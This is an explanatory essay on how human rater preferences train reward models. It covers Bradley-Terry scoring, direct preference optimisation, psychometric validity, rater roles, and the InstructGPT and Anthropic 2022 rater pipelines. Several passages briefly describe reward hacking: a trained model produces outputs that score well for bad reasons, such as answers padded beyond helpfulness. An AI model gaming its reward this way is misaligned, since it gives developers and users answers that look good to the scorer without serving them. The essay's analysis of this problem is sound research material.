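# Validity and power in human preference data used to train reward models

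## How rater judgements become a training target

Human preference data are records of people's judgements about text that a language model has produced. For most records, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks one as better. Companies that build chat assistants buy these records in large numbers and train their models on them using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022, is the landmark example.

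Developers train language models on rater judgements because nobody can write down what a good answer is. A model trained only on a very large body of text predicts what comes next. A developer who wants it to be helpful or harmless has no formula for either property. Raters have none either, but they can usually tell which of two answers is better when they see both. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for the shift from writing rules to learning from judgements.

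"Rater" here means anyone who compares or scores model outputs. The literature also uses "annotator", "labeler" and "crowdworker". The developer usually selects, instructs and pays the raters, often through a contractor, and then treats their answers as evidence of what people want. One can object to this practice both as measurement and as an exercise of power, but either objection has to identify the particular step it applies to.

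### One comparison, followed through

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a running example from PRISM, a 2024 research dataset of people's reactions to many different models. The prompt was a request for the name of the South African president. One model's output was just "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's output, which named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and included a note that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking.

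Each entry in the dataset, called a preference label, contains the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output, but not the reason for the choice. The second output was more up to date, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led the rater to choose it. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Some interfaces also have raters record how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-step scale with no option for a tie, but its researchers reduced each rating to a plain A-or-B choice before training on it.

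In a commercial pipeline, the two outputs a rater compares normally come from the model being trained or a closely related one, after it has learned to imitate human-written answers. Lambert attributes this to differences in models' writing patterns, which make labels on one model's outputs a weaker guide to another's.

The developer then builds a reward model. According to Liu and colleagues, the common method is to take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts this network until chosen outputs tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The network can then score outputs that no person has read, which is its purpose. Using it this way requires considerable extrapolation. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the scores have to carry over from the prompts and outputs in the dataset to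 new ones, and from the raters who happened to take part to a much wider population of users.

Last comes the optimisation. The language model produces answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years the usual one was proximal policy optimisation, PPO) changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

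average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how heavily it counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is an approximation. Without it, optimisation tends to turn up outputs that score well for bad reasons, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

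### From choices to scores

The step from "A beat B" to a number needs a statistical model, and nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73% of choices go to A. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100. A reward of 4 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another score, and doesn't measure an absolute amount of helpfulness.

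Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the recorded choices and looking for the scores that would have made them most probable. If 100 raters compare A and B and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.

If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, two different groups could have produced that result. In the first, all hundred lean mildly towards A, and each would pick B about a quarter of the time if asked again. In the second, 73 firmly prefer A, 27 firmly prefer B, and none would switch. Both groups produce the same fitted gap between A and B. Bradley and Terry's formula describes the first group, because it assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and treats departures from that scale as chance. Liu and colleagues state explicitly the assumption that every rater has the same underlying preference mechanism, and Halpern and colleagues add that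 this makes raters interchangeable. The assumption does little harm where raters mostly agree, and the method has a good record on such tasks. Where raters differ in what they value, fitting the model in effect settles the difference, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The optimisation step can then make the model favour the majority's choice much more strongly than the raters did. At the ideal end point of training, each output's probability is exactly proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(score/β). Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher than B. With β at 1, the trained model produces A 73% of the time, which happens to match the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the odds become exp(10) to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so B almost never appears even though the labels are the same. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally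 that pooling errors that look minor in the scores can grow large once a model has trained against those scores.

### Skipping the separate reward model

Many developers now train without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes the formula for the ideal trained model and solves it for the score. An output's score then equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs to the same prompt, so that last term cancels.

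The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the scores. Training raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order. It doesn't require fitting a reward model or generating new outputs. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that the method beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

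Direct preference optimisation simplifies the engineering but treats raters the same way as before. The same formula connects labels to scores, and it still relies on a single scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the method replaces the reward model with an implicit reward difference, "not with a theory of whose preferences count".

### What others decide before a rater sees an item

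The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are not ground truth as the answers in a mathematical dataset are, because people produce them under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure. Other people set most of those conditions before a rater opens the first item. They decide who rates, what instructions raters receive, how to check the raters' work, and how to combine their labels into one target.

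The developer usually picks a data vendor (a company that organises rating work and sells the results) or an online work platform, which then finds the individual raters. Some developers hire raters directly. Lambert describes vendors as short of capacity and inclined to favour customers with large budgets and famous names, so a small laboratory may not have much choice about whose workforce it gets.

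After settling the contract, the buyer and vendor agree on the guidelines, which are the written instructions on how to judge. Raters are not party to this agreement. The guidelines can be intricate, with explicit priorities and corner cases.

One common way to check judgements is to use gold items, which are test items whose answers somebody has fixed in advance. Another is to discard data. Lambert outlines a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, that runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the early weeks for calibration and expects to discard a larger share of those batches because of quality problems. But "quality" here has to mean something like fitness for what the buyer wanted, so the check also affects which judgements remain in the data.

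The developer alone decides how to combine the labels. The simplest option is to pool all of them and fit one set of scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects first take a majority vote on each pair, so a 73 to 27 split in favour of A enters the training data simply as a win for A. Liu and colleagues describe more elaborate schemes, some of which weight raters by estimated reliability, while others fit different scores for different people or groups. The reliability estimate measures how closely a rater's choices follow the common ranking, so a rater who disagrees is hard to distinguish from one who isn't paying attention. Liu and colleagues regard choosing the target (an average, a subgroup's view or a personal score) as the main difficulty, ahead of fitting the scores.

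The best public figures on the scale of data collection are three years old. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, in weekly batches. Raters wrote a prompt and then chose between two outputs under Meta's criteria. Anthropic's two public datasets of the period, on helpfulness and harmlessness, together hold about 166,000 comparisons. Meta's team also left out of the safety data every pair in which the rater had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because, it said, it believed people would prefer the safer answer. That may be true, but the excluded pairs were evidence against it.

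### Human preference data in 2026

Raters are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback and two other sources. A program can check the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, or a language model can grade the output against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria), with the grades combined into a score. Models also produce preference labels, sometimes by applying written principles.

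Practitioners tend to prefer scoring answers with a program when they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a programmed check returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing, and is harder to exploit than a learned approximation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that checkable rewards work for mathematics and code but not for tasks that are hard to verify. Most open-ended requests for help are hard to verify. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. So the human labels still in use are concentrated on questions where a second rater might reasonably disagree.

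Outsiders can't establish how much human preference labels still influence the newest models. Lambert's chapter describes the balance between human and model-made preference data in the latest systems as unknown. Developers clearly still use human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. The passage on these workers covers fair pay and safe workplaces, but not how many raters there are, who they are or what guidelines they follow.

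The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, chiefly so that people can exercise rights such as copyright and data protection (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" and feedback that users send through buttons in the product, but it gives no figures for either and doesn't describe the raters. Other providers' summaries may be no better. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an August survey by the AI Accountability Lab, graded most of the summaries it assessed at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

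According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the closest alternative is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series of datasets. Vendors' contracts often forbid publication by default. Laboratories normally keep their rater guidelines private too. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT's raters in 2022 but later deleted them, and the copy in circulation is one that Lambert recovered. He describes the link from a developer's written specification, through the data, to the model's behaviour as largely unaudited. Researchers who want to know how raters judge therefore have to rely mostly on academic datasets, their own experiments, and company papers from several years ago.

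## What it would mean for a rating to be a valid measure of value

A researcher who had every label and guideline would still need a way to decide whether the labels measure what the developer thinks they measure. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because they too collect people's answers and treat the scores as evidence of a property nobody can observe directly, which they call the construct. For preference labels, the construct is usually helpfulness or harmlessness or, in more ambitious claims, human values. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct and supports the use people make of it. Psychologists have argued for decades about the two parts of this definition, and their argument affects what researchers can say about raters.

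### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss how to validate a test when there is no accepted measure to compare it with. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. In the example, the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from a set of expected relations like these, which they call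 a nomological network, and that validating a test means checking whether those relations hold.

A similar web for helpfulness might include the predictions that people who receive the preferred answers solve their problems more often, and that cutting padding from an answer doesn't make raters less likely to prefer it.

Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a test's scores, rather than as a property of the test. He applies this definition to ratings and measures of product quality as well as to exams, so it extends easily to ratings of text. A measurement can go wrong by missing part of the construct it is meant to measure or by also picking up something else. Messick also considers the social consequences of using the scores. He treats harm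 as evidence against validity if it results from a flaw in the measurement, and as a problem of social policy if it follows from an accurate measurement.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. People use evidence to find out whether a test meets these conditions, but the evidence doesn't make the test valid.

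The same preference labels can be valid under one of these accounts and invalid under another. Suppose all the raters live in one city, know what they like, and choose accordingly. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the labels are a valid measure of those raters' preferences, however the developer uses them. Using them to train a model for the whole world would be a separate mistake. By Messick's definition, the labels may be valid for a local product and invalid for a global one. So a developer who says the labels are valid and a critic who says they aren't may both be right, if they are using different definitions.

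The causal definition is the hardest to meet when the construct is human values. Individual raters' attitudes exist and can cause choices, but it is much less clear that "what humanity values" is a single further attribute whose variation makes the labels vary. If the phrase only names a summary of many people's attitudes, the summary can't have caused the labels that went into it. Messick's account is more permissive, since a developer could justify using such a summary without claiming to have detected a single underlying attribute.

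### Perfect agreement about the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result, and a measurement can be reliable without being valid. If every rater always chose the longer answer, any two raters would agree on every pair, and each would give the same labels again next month. The labels would be perfectly reliable, but they would measure length rather than value.

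Suppose one pool of raters always chooses the longer answer, and the longer answer is the more helpful one in 60 pairs out of 100. Their labels are right about helpfulness 60% of the time, and adding a thousand more such raters would not change that. Suppose a second pool judges helpfulness, and each rater is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the other raters' errors. Two of these raters agree on only 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a majority vote among three of them is right about 90% of the time. A developer who compared the pools on agreement alone would choose the first, because its raters always agree, even though its labels are less accurate.

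The usual test of a reward model, which checks how well it predicts labels held back from training, wouldn't expose the mistake either. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model trained on the first pool's labels would do extremely well on this test.

Messick calls this kind of contamination construct-irrelevant variance and describes it as *reliable* variance that belongs to some other construct. Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that high internal consistency may lower a test's validity. Reliability still matters, because raters who choose by tossing a coin measure nothing, but agreement can't show which property the raters agree about.

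### Five premises

To read preference labels as a measure of human values, one has to accept five premises:

1. Raters hold preferences over the outputs they compare.
2. The rating task elicits those preferences.
3. The preferences track the value that the developer names.
4. The rater pool can stand in for the people whose values matter.
5. Combining the labels recovers what the raters share.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions in RLHF: that each person has a preference about an output, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They treat these assumptions as matters of degree, and expect them to hold reasonably well when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already have settled views, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. Many comparisons between a plainly good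 output and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions. Describing the result as human values also requires the premises about the named value and the pool.

*Raters hold preferences.* A rater with no view still has to choose a response. If raters saw the same pairs twice and their choices matched no more often than chance, the ratings would record what survey researchers call non-attitudes, not preferences. An occasional change of mind wouldn't refute the premise, since people can have good reasons for changing their minds.

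*The task elicits them.* Choices that change with features unrelated to the outputs, such as which one appears on the left, would be evidence against this. Anthropic's early scale forced raters to record a preference even when they thought two answers were equally good. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which psychologists changed a test's directions from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer", and treat the resulting change in scores as a limit on the test's validity. Raters are usually working for someone, so a similar limit may apply to their ratings.

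*The preferences track the named value.* Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. All of them may answer sincerely and consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the difference. An independent test of helpfulness would refute the premise if the preferred answers failed it, for instance if people who relied on them made more mistakes.

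Testing whether a rating measures value requires agreement about what "value" means. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. If a developer names helpfulness as the target without saying what would count as evidence of it, the claim that ratings measure helpfulness can't be supported or refuted.

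*The pool can stand in for others.* If people outside the pool saw the same pairs under the same instructions and systematically chose differently, the pool would be a poor substitute for them. OpenAI's researchers wrote that their procedure for InstructGPT aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than with "any broader notion of 'human values'" (quoted in Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 2026). Part of this premise isn't empirical. A survey can show whether raters resemble users, but not whether the values that matter are those of users or those of everyone the model's answers affect.

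*Combining the labels recovers what raters share.* This claim would be false if raters were split into stable camps, because a firm majority and a firm minority may have no common ranking. Combining labels can also go wrong in a small group. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. By symmetry, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, which implies that they are equally good, though none of the raters thinks so.

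Some of these failures are more serious than others. If raters have no preferences, a larger pool or a better way of averaging can't help, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues argue that measurement validity comes before aggregation. If the only problem is an unrepresentative pool, the labels still give accurate information about the people in it, and the developer can describe them that way. This fits Cronbach and Meehl's advice that an investigator should state as definitely as possible *how* valid a test is, rather than try to conclude that it "is valid".

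### Preferences and values

The premise that preferences track a value assumes that the two are different, but much of the research literature uses the words interchangeably. Smart and colleagues reviewed how alignment papers treat values. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers on training with preferences, including the InstructGPT paper. They ranked the 576 by citations, dropped those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors read each of these and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

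By one count, 79% of the papers reviewed neither define nor describe what they mean by values, though 90% treat values as measurable. Most (82%) use preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% start from principles. And 91% don't say whose values the model should follow.

The sampling partly accounts for this. Papers that cite the founding work on preference training will mostly be about preference training, so the 82% describes that line of research and can't be generalised to everyone who works on alignment. Smart and colleagues also report that their readers agreed around 85% of the time on average, but the fifteen figures in their table average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value, the question behind the headline result, two readers agreed 75% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two figures on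 the size of rater pools also conflict. Smart and colleagues report that 29 of the 94 papers give the number of raters, and that 77% of the papers that used human raters don't. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. So the exact percentages deserve little weight. The broad finding that few of these papers explain what they mean by values is easier to believe, partly because only a large error would reverse it.

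In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences and values are different things. A preference, as decision theorists use the word, is an ordering of two options. It may stand for a disposition to choose one of them, for liking it more, or for a judgement that it is better all things considered. The ordering doesn't include the reason in any of these readings. Values such as honesty, health and humour are richer concepts, which people use to describe something as well as to approve of it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences out of them. In their model, a person assesses the options against each relevant value, weighs the assessments against one another where that is possible, and then makes a choice, which is the only part of the process that a preference label records.

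The missing steps matter because the kind of model the rater would want depends on why she preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa. If she chose it because it was correct, she would presumably want a short, confident answer the next time the facts are settled, but if she chose it for its caution, she would want the caveats again.

A defender of reward models could reasonably reply that many labels together can reveal why raters prefer some answers, even if a single label doesn't. If the dataset contains short correct answers that were preferred to long wrong ones, training can separate accuracy from length, and the reward model can treat each value as a feature that adds to the score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two answers to this. One is that values aren't always features that a model can identify from the text, since whether an answer is helpful depends on what the person asking was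 trying to do. This seems the weaker answer, because they accept that language models may approximate many evaluative concepts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single score assumes people can always trade one value off against another, when sometimes they can't. In their example, someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find neither better, yet not regard them as equal. More data wouldn't solve this problem, because a rater in the same position has no ranking to give, and a forced choice between A and B records one anyway.

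Even a clear preference may be poor evidence of what a person values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, observe that choices mix values with social pressure, addiction and passing fashion. The data look the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of pressure. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that preferences can be adapted to narrow circumstances or rest on false information. In rating work, a rater might prefer a fluent answer because she doesn't know that it is wrong.

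Economists have tried to repair preferences by excluding choices that people make under such conditions. Edelman and colleagues object that deciding which conditions disqualify a choice requires a judgement about what is good for people, which the preferences can't supply. They propose representing values together with the reasons that support them. They concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so for now it isn't much of a replacement for preference labels.

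### When a useful proxy is enough

A developer could accept most of this criticism and reply that a reward model is meant to steer training towards better outputs, not to measure human values, and that a useful proxy is enough for that. In another passage that Smart and colleagues quote, Burns and colleagues (2023) similarly assumed that a superhuman research model could be aligned well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" without first settling the hard philosophical questions about values.

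Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks. He doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but the score may predict something he does care about. This is a legitimate use of a proxy, and the employer can later compare the scores with the work. A developer who relies on the same defence also needs a result to compare scores with, one that doesn't come from the reward model or from the same kind of label.

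Training makes the check more important because it changes the outputs that the proxy scores. Cronbach and Meehl discuss teachers who coach pupils for a test. If the coaching improves the pupils' thinking, their schoolwork improves along with their scores, and the test remains a good measure of thinking. If it improves only their test-taking, the scores rise alone and the test has poor validity. Optimising a language model against a reward model is a very intensive form of coaching. In the invented example, length was a weak but usable proxy, since longer answers were more helpful in 60 pairs out of 100. A model trained on it will start to produce answers longer than any the raters saw, and its score can keep rising after the extra text has stopped helping. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this down but doesn't show the developer when the proxy has failed.

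The proxy reply is therefore strongest for narrow tasks whose results somebody can check separately, such as following an instruction or summarising an article. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for such limited uses. They note that people readily trade values off when they buy groceries, plan a trip or do mathematics homework, and that most rating questions are about how good something is *of its kind*, such as how well a response follows instructions. A reward model trained on these judgements can guide a system within that setting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think it represents what a person wants across settings or over a long period, so the reply doesn't cover a general assistant that manages someone's affairs for years.

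Preference ratings also work when a company only wants to predict which answers its customers will choose. In that case, the company is trying to measure the customers' preferences, and it can check its raters' labels against the customers' own choices.

But a proxy is useful to somebody, for some purpose. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Labels that make a product pleasant may serve its developer well but fail a user who needed to hear something unwelcome. A company also cannot defend its labels as only a proxy if it sells its model as aligned with human values. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give access to its archives on the basis of such a claim, which nobody had independently evaluated.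 The claim concerned Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles, so it rested at most partly on rater labels. A claim that rested entirely on rater labels would raise the same problem.

The reply that the labels are a useful proxy is weakest on contested questions, such as whether a response about immigration is balanced or whether a joke does harm. People who disagree on such a question will usually also disagree about what would count as an independent check on the answer. Matters of taste, like the choice between two poems, are easier because what people like may be all there is to measure. For balance and harm, a developer who gives this reply still has to say what the labels are a proxy for.

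## Three roles a rater's judgement can have

Suppose a language model writes a joke about a religious minority. The developer thinks the joke is harmless, but most raters mark it as offensive. The developer could correct the labels, treat them as a reason to think again, or act on them without being convinced. The right response depends on why the developer consulted the raters.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for a rater's judgement. Raters *extend* the developer's judgement when they apply the developer's views to cases the developer has no time to decide. They supply *evidence* when they inform the developer about a fact or about what a community thinks. They exercise *authority* when their answer settles a question because of whom they represent. Coyne argues that developers rarely say which role they have in mind, although the choice should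 affect whom they hire, what they ask, and how they check and combine the answers.

### When the developer may overrule a rater

If the raters' role is extension, the developer can overrule them at any time. A rater who marks the joke as offensive is predicting what the developer would say about it, and the developer's own answer shows whether the prediction was right.

If raters' judgements are evidence, the developer has to take them into account. Suppose the joke depends on a word that may be a slur in a dialect the developer doesn't speak. The developer is 80% sure that the word is innocent, odds of 4 to 1. A rater who is right about such words 80% of the time says that it is a slur. That answer is four times as likely if the word is a slur as if it isn't, so the odds are now even. If two more such raters independently say the same, the odds become 16 to 1 that the word is a slur, or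 about 94%. The developer may still overrule all three with better evidence, such as a good dictionary, but not on a first impression. The calculation assumes that the raters are also independent of the developer, because their answers would add nothing if they had learned the word's meaning from the developer.

Raters' judgements can also be evidence of what a community thinks. If they are rating a joke, for example, the developer is trying to find out how many people it offends, and the developer's own reaction counts as one person's. According to Coyne, raters can help either by knowing the community well or by belonging to a pool that represents it.

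If the raters' role is authority, the developer can be certain that the joke is harmless and still have to stop the model from telling it. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature, whose decisions give people a reason to comply even when they think those decisions are mistaken. He doesn't claim that a lone rater has this authority, which would require at least a representative pool and the developer's consent. The authority is also limited. Raters asked about offensiveness have to interpret that word reasonably, so the developer could set aside a verdict that was plainly about something else, such as whether the joke was funny.

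The same label in a dataset, such as "offensive", may record a prediction about the developer, a report about other people or a vote.

### What each role requires of the pipeline

The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the joke, with questions adapted from his examples.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Does this joke fit company policy? | Gold items and agreement among raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
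| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this word a slur? | Agreement among raters | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this joke offensive? | Neither gold items nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to tell this joke? | Neither gold items nor agreement | Whatever method is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

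Gold items suit the extension role because the developer's answer is correct by definition. Agreement among raters is useful when there is one answer to find. If the aim is to learn how opinions are divided, or to let people decide, disagreement is part of the result, and removing the raters who disagree would falsify it.

Even after a developer has settled on a role for raters' judgements, the question has to match the method of combining answers. Suppose 60% of people find the joke offensive, and 100 well-informed raters answer the question "Would most people find this offensive?" All 100 should say yes, so a developer who used the percentage of yes answers to measure community opinion would record 100% instead of 60%. To learn the true percentage, the developer has to ask a representative sample about their own reactions, or ask well-informed raters to estimate it.

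Even an accurate percentage can be the wrong summary. If the minority in the joke makes up 10% of the population, and the joke offends 90% of them but only 5% of everyone else, 13.5% of a perfectly representative sample will find it offensive. Weighting by group could address this, though someone would have to choose the weights. Coyne says that evidence and authority may call for such weighting, whereas extension usually doesn't.

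### Which roles can be combined

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Raters with authority are supposed to speak for the public independently of the developer. They lose that independence if the developer selects them for agreeing with it, trains them on its own worked examples or corrects them when they disagree. For example, a company can't let the public decide whether the joke is acceptable if it dismisses raters who disagree with its staff.

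This is persuasive about a single judgement, but it doesn't settle how much guidance a developer may give. A judge tells a jury what counts as theft without telling it whether the defendant stole anything. Similarly, a developer might tell a representative pool that "offensive" means demeaning to a group, not just tasteless. But if the developer adds enough worked examples to the definition, it begins to determine the raters' judgements. Coyne accepts that the developer chooses the values and the method of combining labels, and he compares the pool to an independent agency that a government sets up and then leaves alone. That comparison requires a limit on how detailed the agency's instructions can be, which he doesn't give.

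Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters can't follow both the developer's opinion of the joke and an independent standard when the two differ. The exception is what Coyne calls a nested case. A developer may have no view of its own about the joke and want the model to avoid whatever the community finds offensive. Raters who report the community's view then also carry out the developer's wishes. Coyne advises selecting these raters for their knowledge of the community rather than their resemblance to the developer.

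A nested arrangement can look like authority from outside, because in both cases the public's view determines what the model does. But in a nested arrangement, the developer could change its mind and adopt another policy the next day without breaking a commitment to the raters.

A judgement can more easily be both evidence and authority. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

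### InstructGPT: raters chosen for agreement

Two pipelines from 2022 show what developers did. Both are now out of date, but the companies that built them published far more about their raters than developers normally do today.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked model outputs by quality. The researchers compared these answers with their own, using a rough cut-off of 75% agreement for both tasks. They also scored candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7, with a rough cut-off of 6. Candidates then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, a question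 OpenAI used because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers made the final choice subjectively.

Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% (about four people each), and Americans made up 17% (about three people).

OpenAI's guidelines asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each term. While collecting training data, the company told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Even then, raters were to prefer the more helpful output if it was *much* more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Under these rules, a rater comparing a mildly offensive joke with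 a refusal might properly choose the joke in one phase and the refusal in the other.

For borderline cases, the guidelines told raters to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Raters could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Most comparisons had only one rater because of the cost.

The screened raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired another group from the same vendors, without screening, to evaluate the finished model. This group agreed more often, 77.3% of the time, although one would expect screening to raise agreement.

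### Anthropic's 2022 data: raters chosen for their writing

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's different approach. Anthropic began with US workers who held the "Master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well.

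The main group eventually had about 30 members, half of them from Upwork. A larger group from Mechanical Turk mostly tried to provoke harmful outputs ("red teaming"). Of the 28 members of the main group who answered a survey, 68% were white, 71% had a degree and none was over 54. In the larger group, 82% of the 115 respondents were white. Anthropic also tried workers from outside the US but judged their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

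Anthropic banned a few people for very poor work but didn't screen raters for agreement. The researchers had considered gold items and peer review, but found that raters who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Screening on those scores could have removed people for having more demanding conversations.

When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they matched the raters about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor and suspect that the sample was unrepresentative. InstructGPT's 72.6% measures agreement between one rater and another, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

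Anthropic wrote that it mostly let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", but in practice it gave them a good deal of guidance. Raters on the helpfulness task could open a page of graded examples, including a reply described as terrible because it quoted an exact air fare, which the model couldn't have known. On the same page, Anthropic told them never to reward false claims and said that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Researchers were also in daily contact with the main group of raters on Slack, where they discussed difficult cases.

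Red teaming left more room for interpretation. A rater might try to get the model to tell the offensive joke and then choose the *more* harmful of two replies. Raters on either task could show that they were nearly indifferent by choosing the weakest preference on the scale, and Anthropic left those comparisons out of the data. Excluding them makes sense if weak preferences are noise, but it discards some of the relevant answers if the aim is to learn how people feel about borderline jokes.

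### Did the developers intend these roles?

Coyne classifies raters' judgements as extension in InstructGPT and as evidence in Anthropic's data. He bases this mainly on how the papers justify their choices, and he acknowledges that the roles are often implicit. But he attributes a clearer purpose to both papers than they express.

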